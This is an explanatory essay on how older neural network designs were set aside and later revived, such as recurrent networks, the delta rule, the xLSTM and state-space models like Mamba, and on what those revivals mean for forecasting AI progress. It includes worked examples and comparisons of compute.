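# Neural network ideas that were set aside and came back, and what this means for AI forecasts

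## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, and their preferred designs have changed several times. Some designs fell out of favour and later came back, including recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and keep a running memory of it, and the mathematically related state-space models. Two other examples are the delta rule, a way of correcting a memory instead of only adding to it, and mixture of experts (MoE), which splits part of a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time.

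The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose trained network anyone can download, now combines the last two of these ideas. On 3 December 2026 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the best public closed model. Its maker is Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes under its product's name, Kimi. Of the 93 layers that process text, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer built on the delta rule, and the other 24 use a form of attention, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026). The mixture of experts comes from the base model, K3, which has 16 active sub-networks out of 896, according to Kimi (2026).

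Both ideas go back to about 1991, when mixture of experts appeared and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced "fast weight" networks, which rewrite a table of short-term memory as they read. The delta rule itself is from 1960, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) added a version of it to the fast weight design. For most of the 25 years after 1991, leading groups built their largest networks without either idea. The 2026 versions combine the old ideas with a good deal of new engineering. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Kimi Delta Attention as an extension of a recent layer with finer control over forgetting. It needed a purpose-built algorithm to run fast on current chips.

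A method counts as set aside when most leading groups have stopped developing it, whether or not anyone has shown that it fails. A revival occurs when such a method later matches the leading method's results in a stated comparison. Revivals raise the question of whether a stock of set-aside methods makes AI progress in general robust. Suppose that full attention, the operation most language models use to compare each piece of a text with every earlier piece, stops yielding improvements, or that a government restricts it. If another method can do the job at a tolerable price, developers lose some time and money but can continue, and otherwise the limit blocks further progress.

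Forecasters need more than a yes or no, so the second question is how to count the replacements. K3 doesn't show that a replacement will always turn up, because one revival doesn't show how many other ideas were never revived, or how much extra compute and time a forced switch would have taken in a year when nobody had done the engineering. To make a useful forecast, forecasters have to identify the latent substitutes, which are methods outside leading use that could replace one in leading use with some extra compute and time. They also have to estimate the delay, meaning how much later a given capability would arrive if the technique were unavailable.

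### Layers, tokens and loss

A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) describes the networks of the late 1970s and 1980s as layered sets of simple computing elements that take input from each other. That description still fits, but the scale has changed. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token.

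Tokens are the units a language model reads. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, usually fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies now range from tens of thousands of entries to a few hundred thousand (0xkato, 2026, *How LLMs Actually Work*). In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens fill two or three pages and 100,000 are about the length of a novel.

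The model's basic task is to predict the next token. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Averaging over many positions produces a single number, the next-token prediction loss, and lower is better. (Two designs are only comparable on this number if they share a tokenizer and a test text, since a model that reads longer pieces has fewer but harder guesses to make.)

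Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The model predicts a batch of text, and backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, is the model's training compute.

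Operation counts don't measure how many operations can run at the same time, which matters a lot in the history of recurrent networks. The chips that train these models are fast because they do thousands of operations at once. A design in which each step needs the result of the one before can be slow to train even if it needs few operations in total.

### Recurrence and attention

To guess the next token, a model needs some access to the earlier ones. A recurrent layer provides this through a state, a fixed-size block of numbers. At each token, the layer combines the old state with the new token to make a new state, and reads its output from that. The layer keeps nothing else of the earlier text, so the ten-thousandth token takes exactly as much computation as the tenth, but any information the state didn't keep is lost. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman,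 2025) describes the conventional version, in which each new state also passes through a nonlinear function. The layer then has to finish token 500 before it can begin token 501, and modern chips handle this waiting badly.

A full attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value, and keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own, and gets a score for each. A function called softmax exaggerates the gaps between the scores and turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of all the values. During training the whole text is known in advance, so all the comparisons can run at the same time.

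The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. An attention layer runs many "heads" side by side. The table gives the counts for one head with keys and values of 128 numbers each, a common size, and for a recurrent layer whose state is a 128-by-128 grid of numbers.

| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer: state updates | 1,000 | 100,000 |
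| Full attention: comparisons | 500,500 | about 5 billion |
| Recurrent layer: numbers held in memory | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Full attention: numbers held in memory | 256,000 | 25.6 million |

When a text is 100 times longer, the recurrent layer does 100 times as much work and full attention does 10,000 times as much. That comparison makes recurrence look somewhat better than it is, because updating and reading a 128-by-128 table takes about as much arithmetic as 128 comparisons. With that correction, attention takes about 4 times as much work as recurrence for the 1,000-token text and about 390 times as much for the 100,000-token one. For very short texts, attention takes less work than recurrence. These figures cover only the mixing of information between tokens. The rest of the network handles each token separately, takes the same amount of work under either design, and accounts for most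 of the total work when texts are short.

The memory rows matter most once the model is in use. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token. With long texts, this reading often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another open model, contrasts the growing cache with the fixed-size state of Kimi Delta Attention. The model uses three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each layer of full attention. A model like this, which mixes recurrent layers with some full-attention layers, is called a hybrid model.

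Linear attention connects the two designs. Without the softmax, the multiplications in attention can be regrouped so that the layer no longer has to keep each key and value separately. Instead, it adds the product of each pair into one table of fixed size and multiplies the query by that table. This makes it a recurrent layer, and Schlag and colleagues showed that it is formally the same as the fast weight networks of the early 1990s, apart from a normalising step. Irie and Gershman point out, however, that the softmax is what lets attention pick sharply among a large number of stored items, and that without it even an endlessly growing store is no more powerful than the fixed table.

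### Comparing methods by compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its training compute, size or data. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the training compute an older method needs to reach a given error, divided by the compute a newer method needs to reach the same error. If the older method takes 4 × 10²¹ operations and the newer one takes 10²¹, the CEG is 4.

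The same number is also a first estimate of how much more compute a developer would need if it lost the newer method. With a CEG of 4, it would have to find four times the compute, or wait until it could. This estimate has two limitations. First, the gain may not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, because the advantage of some methods grows with the size of the training run. A CEG of 4 in a small experiment might still be 4 in a large run, or it might be 40, so the figure means little without the amount of compute at which it was measured. Second, a CEG covers only training. A recurrent layer could need more compute to train than attention and still be cheaper for a company whose customers submit whole novels, because the layer has no growing cache to store.

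### Three senses of "abandoned"

When people say that the field abandoned an idea, they may mean that someone refuted it, that it lost out to a competing idea, or that nobody ever gave it enough compute. These cases look much the same from outside, because researchers stop publishing on the idea in all three, but they affect a forecast very differently.

Refutation means that a proof or a decisive experiment showed the idea can't do what its supporters wanted. For example, Schlag and colleagues note that linear attention, which stores associations in a fixed-size table, can return stored values without interference only if their keys are all at right angles to each other. A 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such keys, so a 129th association interferes with those already stored. More training doesn't change this, so the limit refutes only the claim that such a layer could replace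 full attention where exact recall of a long text matters. Linear attention later returned in modified forms that are still subject to this limit. Schlag and colleagues added the delta rule, which lets the network overwrite associations, and hybrid models keep some full attention layers that can access individual earlier tokens.

An outcompeted idea still works, but researchers leave it for a rival that reaches the same loss with less compute or trains faster on the available chips. This happened to the recurrent networks that led language modelling before the transformer, the attention-based design introduced in 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two, the recurrent networks kept improving with more compute, but the transformers improved faster. Such rankings depend on conditions such as the hardware, the length of the texts and how much tuning each design received, so they can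 change if those conditions do.

Other ideas never had a proper trial. Stanford HAI recounts that backpropagation got its influential demonstration in 1986, but that Geoffrey Hinton and his students could only show what deeper networks could do with it 25 years later, when they had a large image collection and computers many orders of magnitude more powerful. In 1995, neither sceptics nor believers had an experiment to support their view. The categories can overlap, since a method may have lost fairly at one scale and never been tested at a scale a thousand times larger.

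Outcompeted ideas matter most for forecasting because someone has trained them alongside the leading method. That provides a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), or at least the data to estimate one, so a forecaster can ask how long developers would take to make up that much compute. Ideas that never had enough compute probably hold the larger surprises, but a forecaster can only assign them a wide range of possible values, including zero. A refuted idea should get no weight as a direct replacement for the leading method until someone changes the design enough that the refutation no longer applies. A long list of forgotten methods is therefore weak evidence that progress is robust, and a short list of methods recently compared at large scale would be much better evidence. The larger the training runs in those comparisons, the less a forecaster has to extrapolate.

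## Recurrent networks: from the LSTM to the xLSTM

Before 2017 the usual recurrent layer in language models was the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Developers set it aside largely because it trained too slowly on parallel chips. Later engineering has removed much of this problem for recurrent networks.

### The LSTM and the problem it solved

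To train a recurrent network, backpropagation has to work back through the tokens as well as through the layers. At each token it multiplies the training signal by the slope of that step, meaning how much the new state changes when the old state changes a little. If the slope is 0.9 everywhere, a signal that travels back 100 tokens shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing about how an early word affects a late one. This is the vanishing gradient problem. (With a slope of 1.1 the signal grows about 14,000-fold instead, which is no better.)

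The LSTM gets around the problem with a second memory, the cell state c, which each step changes mainly by addition:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(cₜ)

Here c̃ₜ is the candidate, the new content that could enter the cell state, and hₜ is the output, which goes to the next layer and is also used at the next token. The multipliers f, i and o are gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the updated cell state goes into the output. The layer computes each gate by taking a weighted sum of the current token xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁ and applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. It computes the candidate from the same two inputs, but uses tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, instead of the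 sigmoid.

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Old content stayed in the cell state, so the derivative of the cell state from one step to the next was exactly 1, and the training signal kept its size however far back it went. The forget gate was added in 2000, according to *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024). With the gate at 0.99, about 37% of the signal remains after 100 tokens. A gate near 0 clears content that is no longer needed.

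The same gates made training slow. Each gate at token 4,096 needs the output at token 4,095, which depends on the gates at token 4,095, and so on back to the start. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014 is a simpler relative with one state and no separate cell:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·h̃ₜ

The GRU's update gate z sets the mix of the old state hₜ₋₁ and the candidate h̃. Both z and h̃ depend on hₜ₋₁, so the GRU also can't compute a step until the previous one is finished.

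### Gates that depend only on the input

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) tried the most direct repair, deleting hₜ₋₁ from the gates and the candidate. In their minGRU, zₜ and h̃ₜ depend only on the current token. They also dropped the tanh on the candidate, which had limited the size of the state. The update formula is unchanged. The minLSTM applies the same idea to the LSTM and also removes the output gate.

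With the gates known in advance, every step has the form hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where aₜ = 1 − zₜ and bₜ = zₜ·h̃ₜ are numbers the chip can compute for all tokens at once. Two such steps in a row make a single step of the same form:

h₂ = a₂·(a₁·h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)·h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The pair (a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) combines into (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). This operation is associative, so joining steps 1 and 2 before adding step 3 gives (a₃a₂a₁, a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃), and so does joining steps 2 and 3 before putting step 1 in front. The chip can therefore join steps in the middle of a text before it knows the state at the beginning.

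A parallel scan uses this freedom. An example with four tokens has a starting state of 0, update gates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25, and candidates of 4, 10, 6 and 8. In the first round, the scan combines each step with the one just before it. In the second, it combines each result with the result two places earlier.

| Token | Pair (a, b) at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
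| 1 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (0.8, 2) | (0.4, 3.6) | (0.4, 3.6) | 3.6 |
| 3 | (0.5, 3) | (0.4, 4) | (0.2, 4.8) | 4.8 |
| 4 | (0.75, 2) | (0.375, 4.25) | (0.15, 5.6) | 5.6 |

In round 2, the scan computes the state for token 4 by joining (0.4, 3.6), which covers tokens 1 and 2, with (0.375, 4.25), which covers tokens 3 and 4. The result is 0.375 × 3.6 + 4.25 = 5.6. Processing one token at a time gives the same states: 2, then 0.8 × 2 + 2 = 3.6, then 0.5 × 3.6 + 3 = 4.8, then 0.75 × 4.8 + 2 = 5.6.

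The scan does more arithmetic than the loop (15 multiplications and additions here, against 8), but it needs only two sequential rounds where the loop needs four. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, so 4,096 tokens take 12 rounds. The scan can't start in an ordinary GRU, because the value of a for token 3 depends on the state after token 2.

Feng and colleagues timed one training step on a T4, a modest data-centre chip:

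| Text length | minGRU against GRU | minLSTM against LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 175 times faster | 235 times faster |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,324 times faster | 1,361 times faster |

The ratio rises with length because the old layers' time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the minLSTM's rose only from 2.97 to 3.41 milliseconds. These ratios somewhat overstate the new layers' speed advantage. Feng and colleagues wrote all four layers in plain PyTorch, a general programming library, to compare them on equal terms, but the LSTM that ships with PyTorch is much faster than a plain one. The new layers also used about 88% more memory.

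The paper by Feng and colleagues is good evidence about speed but very weak evidence about language models, because its quality tests were tiny. In the language test, models predicted Shakespeare one character at a time, on a text of a few million characters at most. The minGRU reached a loss of 1.548, the minLSTM 1.555 and a transformer 1.547. The other tests were a synthetic copying task and some simulated robot locomotion. The experiments ran on chips with 16 GB of memory, and Feng and colleagues expect, but didn't show, that the results would carry over to larger scales.

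Deleting hₜ₋₁ also makes a single layer less capable. On the copying task, one minGRU layer scored 37%, two scored 97% and three scored 99.5%. Stacking helps because the second layer's input already contains a summary of earlier tokens, so its gates can respond to context. But in an interview with RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, Feng's team points to a 2024 theoretical result on state tracking, which means following something through a long series of changes, such as which cup a ball is under. Stacked layers without the dependence on the previous state can't solve such problems in general at any fixed depth, though the old LSTM can.

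The minGRU had a forerunner, also mentioned in the interview. In 2018, a year after the transformer, Eric Martin and Chris Cundy published a gated recurrent layer trained by parallel scan, and the minGRU is the same layer minus one activation function. The scan algorithm itself is older than the LSTM. The main fix was therefore published long before recurrent models became popular again, but for several years few groups used it. A forecaster who counted only the time needed to invent a substitute, and not the time needed for people to adopt it, would have got this case badly wrong.

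### The xLSTM's exponential gates and matrix memory

Hochreiter's group in Linz, Austria, enlarged the LSTM instead of trimming it. Pöppel and colleagues list three weaknesses in the old design: it can't be trained in parallel, it is bad at replacing a stored value when a better one appears, and each memory cell holds only a single number.

Exponential gating addresses the replacement problem. The old input gate can't exceed 1. In the xLSTM the input gate is an exponential with no upper limit, and the layer divides what it has stored by a running total of the gates. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) writes out the version with single-number cells, which in the notation above is:

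cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ

nₜ = fₜ·nₜ₋₁ + iₜ

hₜ = oₜ·cₜ/nₜ

The output is then a weighted average of all the values the layer has received. Suppose it stored the value 10 with an input gate of e⁰ = 1, and now receives the value 50 with an input gate of e⁵, about 148. If the forget and output gates are both 1, the output is (10 + 148 × 50)/149, or about 49.7. The new value has almost entirely replaced the old one, even though the forget gate stayed open. Exponentials soon get too large for a chip to represent, so the layer subtracts a running maximum from the exponents, which leaves the output unchanged.

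To increase capacity, the mLSTM variant replaces each number with a table. At each token, it shrinks the table by the forget gate and adds the product of a value and a key, scaled by the input gate. Apart from the gates and the division, this is the linear attention of the previous section. The mLSTM's gates don't depend on the previous output, so it can train on tokens in parallel. A second variant, the sLSTM, keeps the single-number cells, and its gates still depend on the previous output, so it has to process tokens one at a time.

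The Linz group used only the mLSTM in its large models. These models keep little of the 1997 layer, mainly the gated, additive update of a cell. Even the exponential gate may not matter much in the mLSTM. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025), from the same group, compared it with an ordinary sigmoid gate in models of 160 million parameters. In the reference versions, the two gates gave perplexities (e raised to the power of the loss) of about 21, within 0.01 of each other.

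### The scaling comparison with transformers

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the xLSTM as a substitute for full attention. It covers 672 training runs, 292 with transformers and 380 with xLSTMs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with training compute from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023. Both kinds of model used the same web text, tokenizer and training recipe, and most runs used texts of 8,192 tokens.

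In one part of the study, Beck and colleagues fixed the model sizes and varied the number of training tokens per parameter from 22 to 2,200. In another, they fixed the compute and looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens. They counted all the operations because the usual estimate of training compute, six times parameters times tokens, leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with each other, which is where the two designs differ.

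At every compute budget in the study, the xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer. It needed less compute to reach a given loss, so its compute-equivalent gain over full attention is above 1 in this range. Based on these results, a developer who could no longer use full attention and cared only about next-token loss could switch to the xLSTM without needing more training compute.

Beck and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the xLSTM's advantage. When each model's compute budget is split optimally between parameters and training data, loss depends on the number of parameters in nearly the same way for both designs. Recurrence takes less compute than attention at these text lengths, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. If this explanation is right, the advantage comes from the compute that attention requires and should grow with the length of the text. The runs at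 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens fit this. As texts got longer, the best transformer for a given budget got markedly smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size. The xLSTM was ahead at all three lengths.

### How well the scaling result holds up

The people who ran this comparison also developed the xLSTM, and several of them work at NXAI, a company built around it. They trained both kinds of model with a recipe from their earlier xLSTM model, which may have suited the transformers less well. However, the best transformer size grew with compute at a rate (an exponent of 0.575) close to an outside group's estimate of 0.571, so the transformer baseline doesn't appear to be faulty.

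Extrapolating to larger models is riskier. Beck and colleagues fitted a power law to each design, and the transformer's exponent is slightly higher at every token-to-parameter ratio for which they report both. At 22 tokens per parameter it is 0.050 against 0.047, so the transformer's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows. If these trends continued, the xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain would shrink by 5% to 13% with each tenfold increase in compute. At the 13% rate, a gain of 1.5 at the top of the tested range would be gone after another thousandfold increase. The exponents have no error bars, and differences this small could be noise, but they don't support the idea that the xLSTM's lead widens with scale.

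The tested range is also well below the scale of current practice. Training a model with as many active parameters as Kimi's K3 (104 billion) on only 22 tokens per parameter would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 17 times as many as the largest run in the study used.

A more serious problem is that the study's baseline transformers, unlike K3, were dense, with no mixture of experts, and ran full attention in every layer. Beck and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts and hybrid models to future work. Attention can also be made to use less compute without switching to recurrence. In *MesaNet*, a study mostly from Google, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models that differed only in the layer that mixes tokens. One was a transformer whose attention reached back only 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity averaged 13.97 over six test sets, against 14.03 for the xLSTM.

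The *MesaNet* experiments also show that average loss can obscure differences between models. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the full transformer near the beginning of a text, especially in the first 64 tokens, and worse further on. On test passages averaging 78 tokens, the xLSTM's perplexity was slightly lower than the transformer's, 26.93 against 27.16. On government reports, at the full training length of 2,048 tokens, it was higher, 10.00 against 9.69. On tasks that require recalling a fact stated earlier in the text, the xLSTM scored 39% and the transformer 52%. Von Oswald and colleagues compared models with equal parameter counts, not equal compute, so this doesn't contradict the Linz result, but a 13-point deficit in recall is a large drawback when the reduction in loss is small.

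The largest xLSTM follows the same pattern. In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens. It averaged 0.260 on six benchmarks, which placed it in the middle among models of its size. The strongest transformer in the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.379. The paper attributes the gap to the best models' larger and better training data. That is plausible for Qwen but less convincing for DCLM-7B, a transformer that was trained on largely the same web text as the xLSTM and averaged 0.282. A version of the xLSTM with extra training on long texts scored 20% on a test of retrieval and tracking at 131,000 tokens. At that length, the model has to fit everything it has read into a state no bigger than a similar transformer's cache for 128 tokens.

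In return, the xLSTM generates text quickly. With a 16,000-token prompt on a single chip, the largest xLSTM in the scaling study produced each new token faster than the smallest transformer.

No group outside Linz seems to have repeated the equal-compute comparison by December 2026. The closest follow-up, *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026), found the xLSTM ahead of two other recurrent designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, in nearly every setting, but it doesn't settle how any of them compares with attention. Gated DeltaNet came out slightly ahead of the xLSTM in the *MesaNet* tests, so the ranking among recurrent layers seems to depend on the test. It seems that recurrence can match full attention on loss, up to a few billion parameters, but falls short on recall. It is unknown how much of the equal-compute lead would remain against a 2026 baseline.

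### Training a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

The minGRU and the mLSTM both gain their speed by removing the link from the previous state to the gates. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, ICLR 2026), a paper from Apple, shows how to keep the link and still train in parallel.

Their approach is to stop treating the text as a loop. Each state must satisfy hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), so a text of 500 tokens gives 500 equations in 500 unknown states, and the method guesses all of them at once. For each token it then computes the error rₜ, meaning how far the guess is from satisfying its equation, and the slope Jₜ of the step at that guess. If every step were a straight line, the corrections δ that fix all the errors would obey

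δₜ = Jₜ·δₜ₋₁ + rₜ

This has the same form as the minGRU's update, with known numbers in place of a and b, so a parallel scan solves it. Because the straight-line approximation is inexact, the corrected states are still slightly off, and the method repeats the procedure starting from them. This is Newton's method, usually taught as a way to find the root of a single equation.

In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens, which would be slower than the plain loop. For the versions of the GRU and LSTM that Danieli and colleagues tested, three rounds were enough, both at the start of training and at the end. Their code ran up to 665 times faster than a naive loop. A dissertation, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), gives a more general condition. If a recurrence is predictable, the number of sequential steps grows only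 with the square of the logarithm of the length. For 4,096 tokens, that is on the order of 144 steps.

Danieli and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters with these layers, which they call ParaGRU and ParaLSTM. The ParaGRU model had a perplexity of 9.19 and the ParaLSTM model 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a state-space model. This is outside evidence that recurrent models can match a transformer on loss, but the training runs were short, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all four models scored between 23% and 27%, about the same as guessing.

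The clearer gains are in state tracking. Danieli and colleagues gave single-layer models several synthetic tasks, with these results:

| Layer | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Copying | Shuffles of five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM and GRU | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ParaLSTM | 100% | 94% | 67% | 38% |
| ParaGRU | 100% | 90% | 63% | 40% |
| Mamba2 | 52% | 44% | 55% | 36% |
| Transformer | 53% | 57% | 100% | 28% |

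In the parity task, a model must determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so random guessing scores 50%. The ParaLSTM and ParaGRU solve it because their gates can respond to the running answer. In the shuffling task, a model must work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements. The ParaLSTM and ParaGRU do hardly better than Mamba2 on this task, while the original LSTM and GRU get perfect scores.

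Danieli and colleagues attribute that failure to a simplification in their layers, where each entry of the state depends on its own previous value but not on those of the other entries. If every entry depended on all the others, joining two steps in the scan would mean multiplying two square matrices, which for a state of 128 entries takes about 2 million multiplications instead of 128. ParaRNN therefore restores the gates' dependence on the past, but not the original LSTM's mixing between memory cells. The method doesn't require this simplification. Danieli and colleagues point to matrix structures that would allow some mixing with less computation, but they haven't yet trained a language model with one.

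## State-space models: from control theory to Mamba

A state-space model is a linear recurrence that comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Around 1960 control engineers, Rudolf Kalman foremost among them, began to describe such systems with two equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The state x is a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's height and speed, and x′ is its rate of change. The input u is what the pilot does, and the output y is what the instruments show. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how the input changes the state, and C how the output depends on the state. Machine-learning papers usually write h for the state and x for the input, as the previous section did, so the equations become h′ = Ah + Bx and y = Ch.

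### One system, computed in two ways

The equations run in continuous time, but text arrives one token at a time. To discretise the system, one chooses a step length Δ and works out how far the state moves in one step. A standard method, zero-order hold, assumes that the input stays constant during the step. The solution is then exact:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ, where a = exp(ΔA) and b = A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − 1)B

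With a single number as the state, this is easy to do by hand. Take A = −1, so that the state decays when there is no input, with B = 1, C = 2 and Δ = 0.693. Then a and b are both 0.5. Starting from a state of 0, the inputs 4, 6 and 2 give:

| Step | Input | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 6 |

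The same outputs can be computed as weighted sums of the inputs, without computing any state. Each input has weight 1 in the output at its own step, 0.5 one step later and 0.25 two steps later (C·b, C·a·b and C·a²·b). The third output is therefore 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 6. Sliding a fixed list of weights along a sequence is called a convolution, and the fast Fourier transform computes a long convolution in roughly n log n operations, without going through the tokens in order.

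A model built this way can train as a convolution, on all tokens at once, and then generate text as a recurrence that stores only its state. Doing both requires a, b and C to be the same at every token. In a real layer, each token is a list of numbers, so the layer runs a separate system for each entry, each with a state of perhaps 64 numbers.

### HiPPO and S4

The results that first drew attention to state-space models date from 2020 to 2024. Later models have surpassed all of those results.

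With 64 numbers in the state, A has 4,096 entries, and a poor choice makes the state forget too soon or grow without limit. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, derived a good choice from a precise goal. They treated the input so far as a curve and asked which polynomial fits it best. The state holds that polynomial's coefficients, and A and B are whatever keeps the fit optimal as new input arrives. If all of the past counts equally, the update at step k is

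c ← (1 − A/k)·c + (B/k)·x

With rows and columns numbered from 0, the entry of A in row n and column m is √(2n+1)·√(2m+1) below the diagonal, n + 1 on the diagonal, and 0 above it. The entry of B in row n is √(2n+1).

For the first coefficient, the relevant entries of A and B are both 1, so the update is (1 − 1/k) times the old value plus 1/k times the input. This is a running average, so the inputs 4, 6 and 2 give 4, 5 and 4. The second row raises its coefficient when the input is above that average and lowers it when the input is below, so it records whether the curve has been rising. Further rows add finer detail. If the state has only one coefficient, and the step length may depend on the input and the state, the same derivation produces the GRU's update from the previous section, so gated recurrent networks had already been using the simplest case of this scheme without the theory.

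HiPPO drew attention for its result on permuted MNIST, a test in which a network sees the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in scrambled order and has to name the digit. It scored 98.3%, beating the best earlier recurrent network by more than one percentage point, and also beat transformers. But Gu and colleagues had put HiPPO's memory inside an ordinary recurrent network, which still had to train one step at a time.

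S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in 2021, made the long convolution practical to compute. The convolution's weights require thousands of successive powers of A, and each one takes a lot of computation when A is a full matrix. If A is diagonal, each number in the state evolves separately, as in the worked example, so computing a power of A only means raising single numbers to that power. HiPPO's matrix can't be made diagonal in a numerically stable way, so S4 split it into a part that can be and a small correction, and handled the two separately. S4 became known as the first model to do better than guessing on Path-X, a task that presents an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and asks whether a line connects two dots.

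### Mamba and Mamba-2

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that early state-space models did well on images and sound, but several versions designed for language did noticeably worse than transformers. A likely reason is that their parameters were fixed. In the worked example, every input fades by half at each step, whether it is a filler word or a name that matters later in the text.

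Mamba, published by Gu and Tri Dao in December 2023, computes Δ, B and C afresh from each token. With A = −1 as before, a step length of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new token a weight of 1%, while a step length of 5 keeps 0.7% and gives the new token 99.3%. The step length therefore acts as a gate that depends only on the current input. In this one-number case, the formula is the same as that of the minGRU, which Feng and colleagues arrived at a year later by simplifying the GRU. Because the weights now differ from token to token, the convolution no longer works, and Mamba trains with a parallel scan instead. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, which drew language-model developers' attention to state-space models.

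The scan makes poor use of the parts of a chip that are built for multiplying matrices. Mamba-2 (Dao and Gu, 2024) gets around this by simplifying A further, so that the whole state in one head shrinks by a single factor αₜ at each token. The contribution of token 1 to the output at token 3 is then

α₃·α₂·(C₃·B₁)·x₁

with the step length absorbed into B. This is attention with other names. C₃ is the query, B₁ the key and x₁ the value, and the decay factors stand where the softmax would be. If every α is 1, what remains is linear attention. Mamba-2 cuts a text into chunks, computes each chunk by matrix multiplication as attention does, and passes the state from one chunk to the next, so the total cost still grows in proportion to length. Dao and Gu measured the new layer as two to eight times faster than Mamba's. The simplification has a price, however: Lahoti and colleagues note that Mamba-2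 does worse than the original when both spend the same effort on generation.

### Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues, a group that includes both of Mamba's inventors, changed three things in the 2026 version.

One is the discretisation. The Mamba paper specified zero-order hold, but the released code used the cruder b = Δ·B, which gives 0.69 instead of 0.5 in the worked example. Nobody had justified this shortcut until Lahoti and colleagues derived it as a first-order approximation. They replaced it with a weighted mix of the inputs at the two ends of each step, so every update uses the previous token as well as the current one. Together with learned offsets to B and C, this change lowered the perplexity of a 440-million-parameter model from 16.68 to 15.72.

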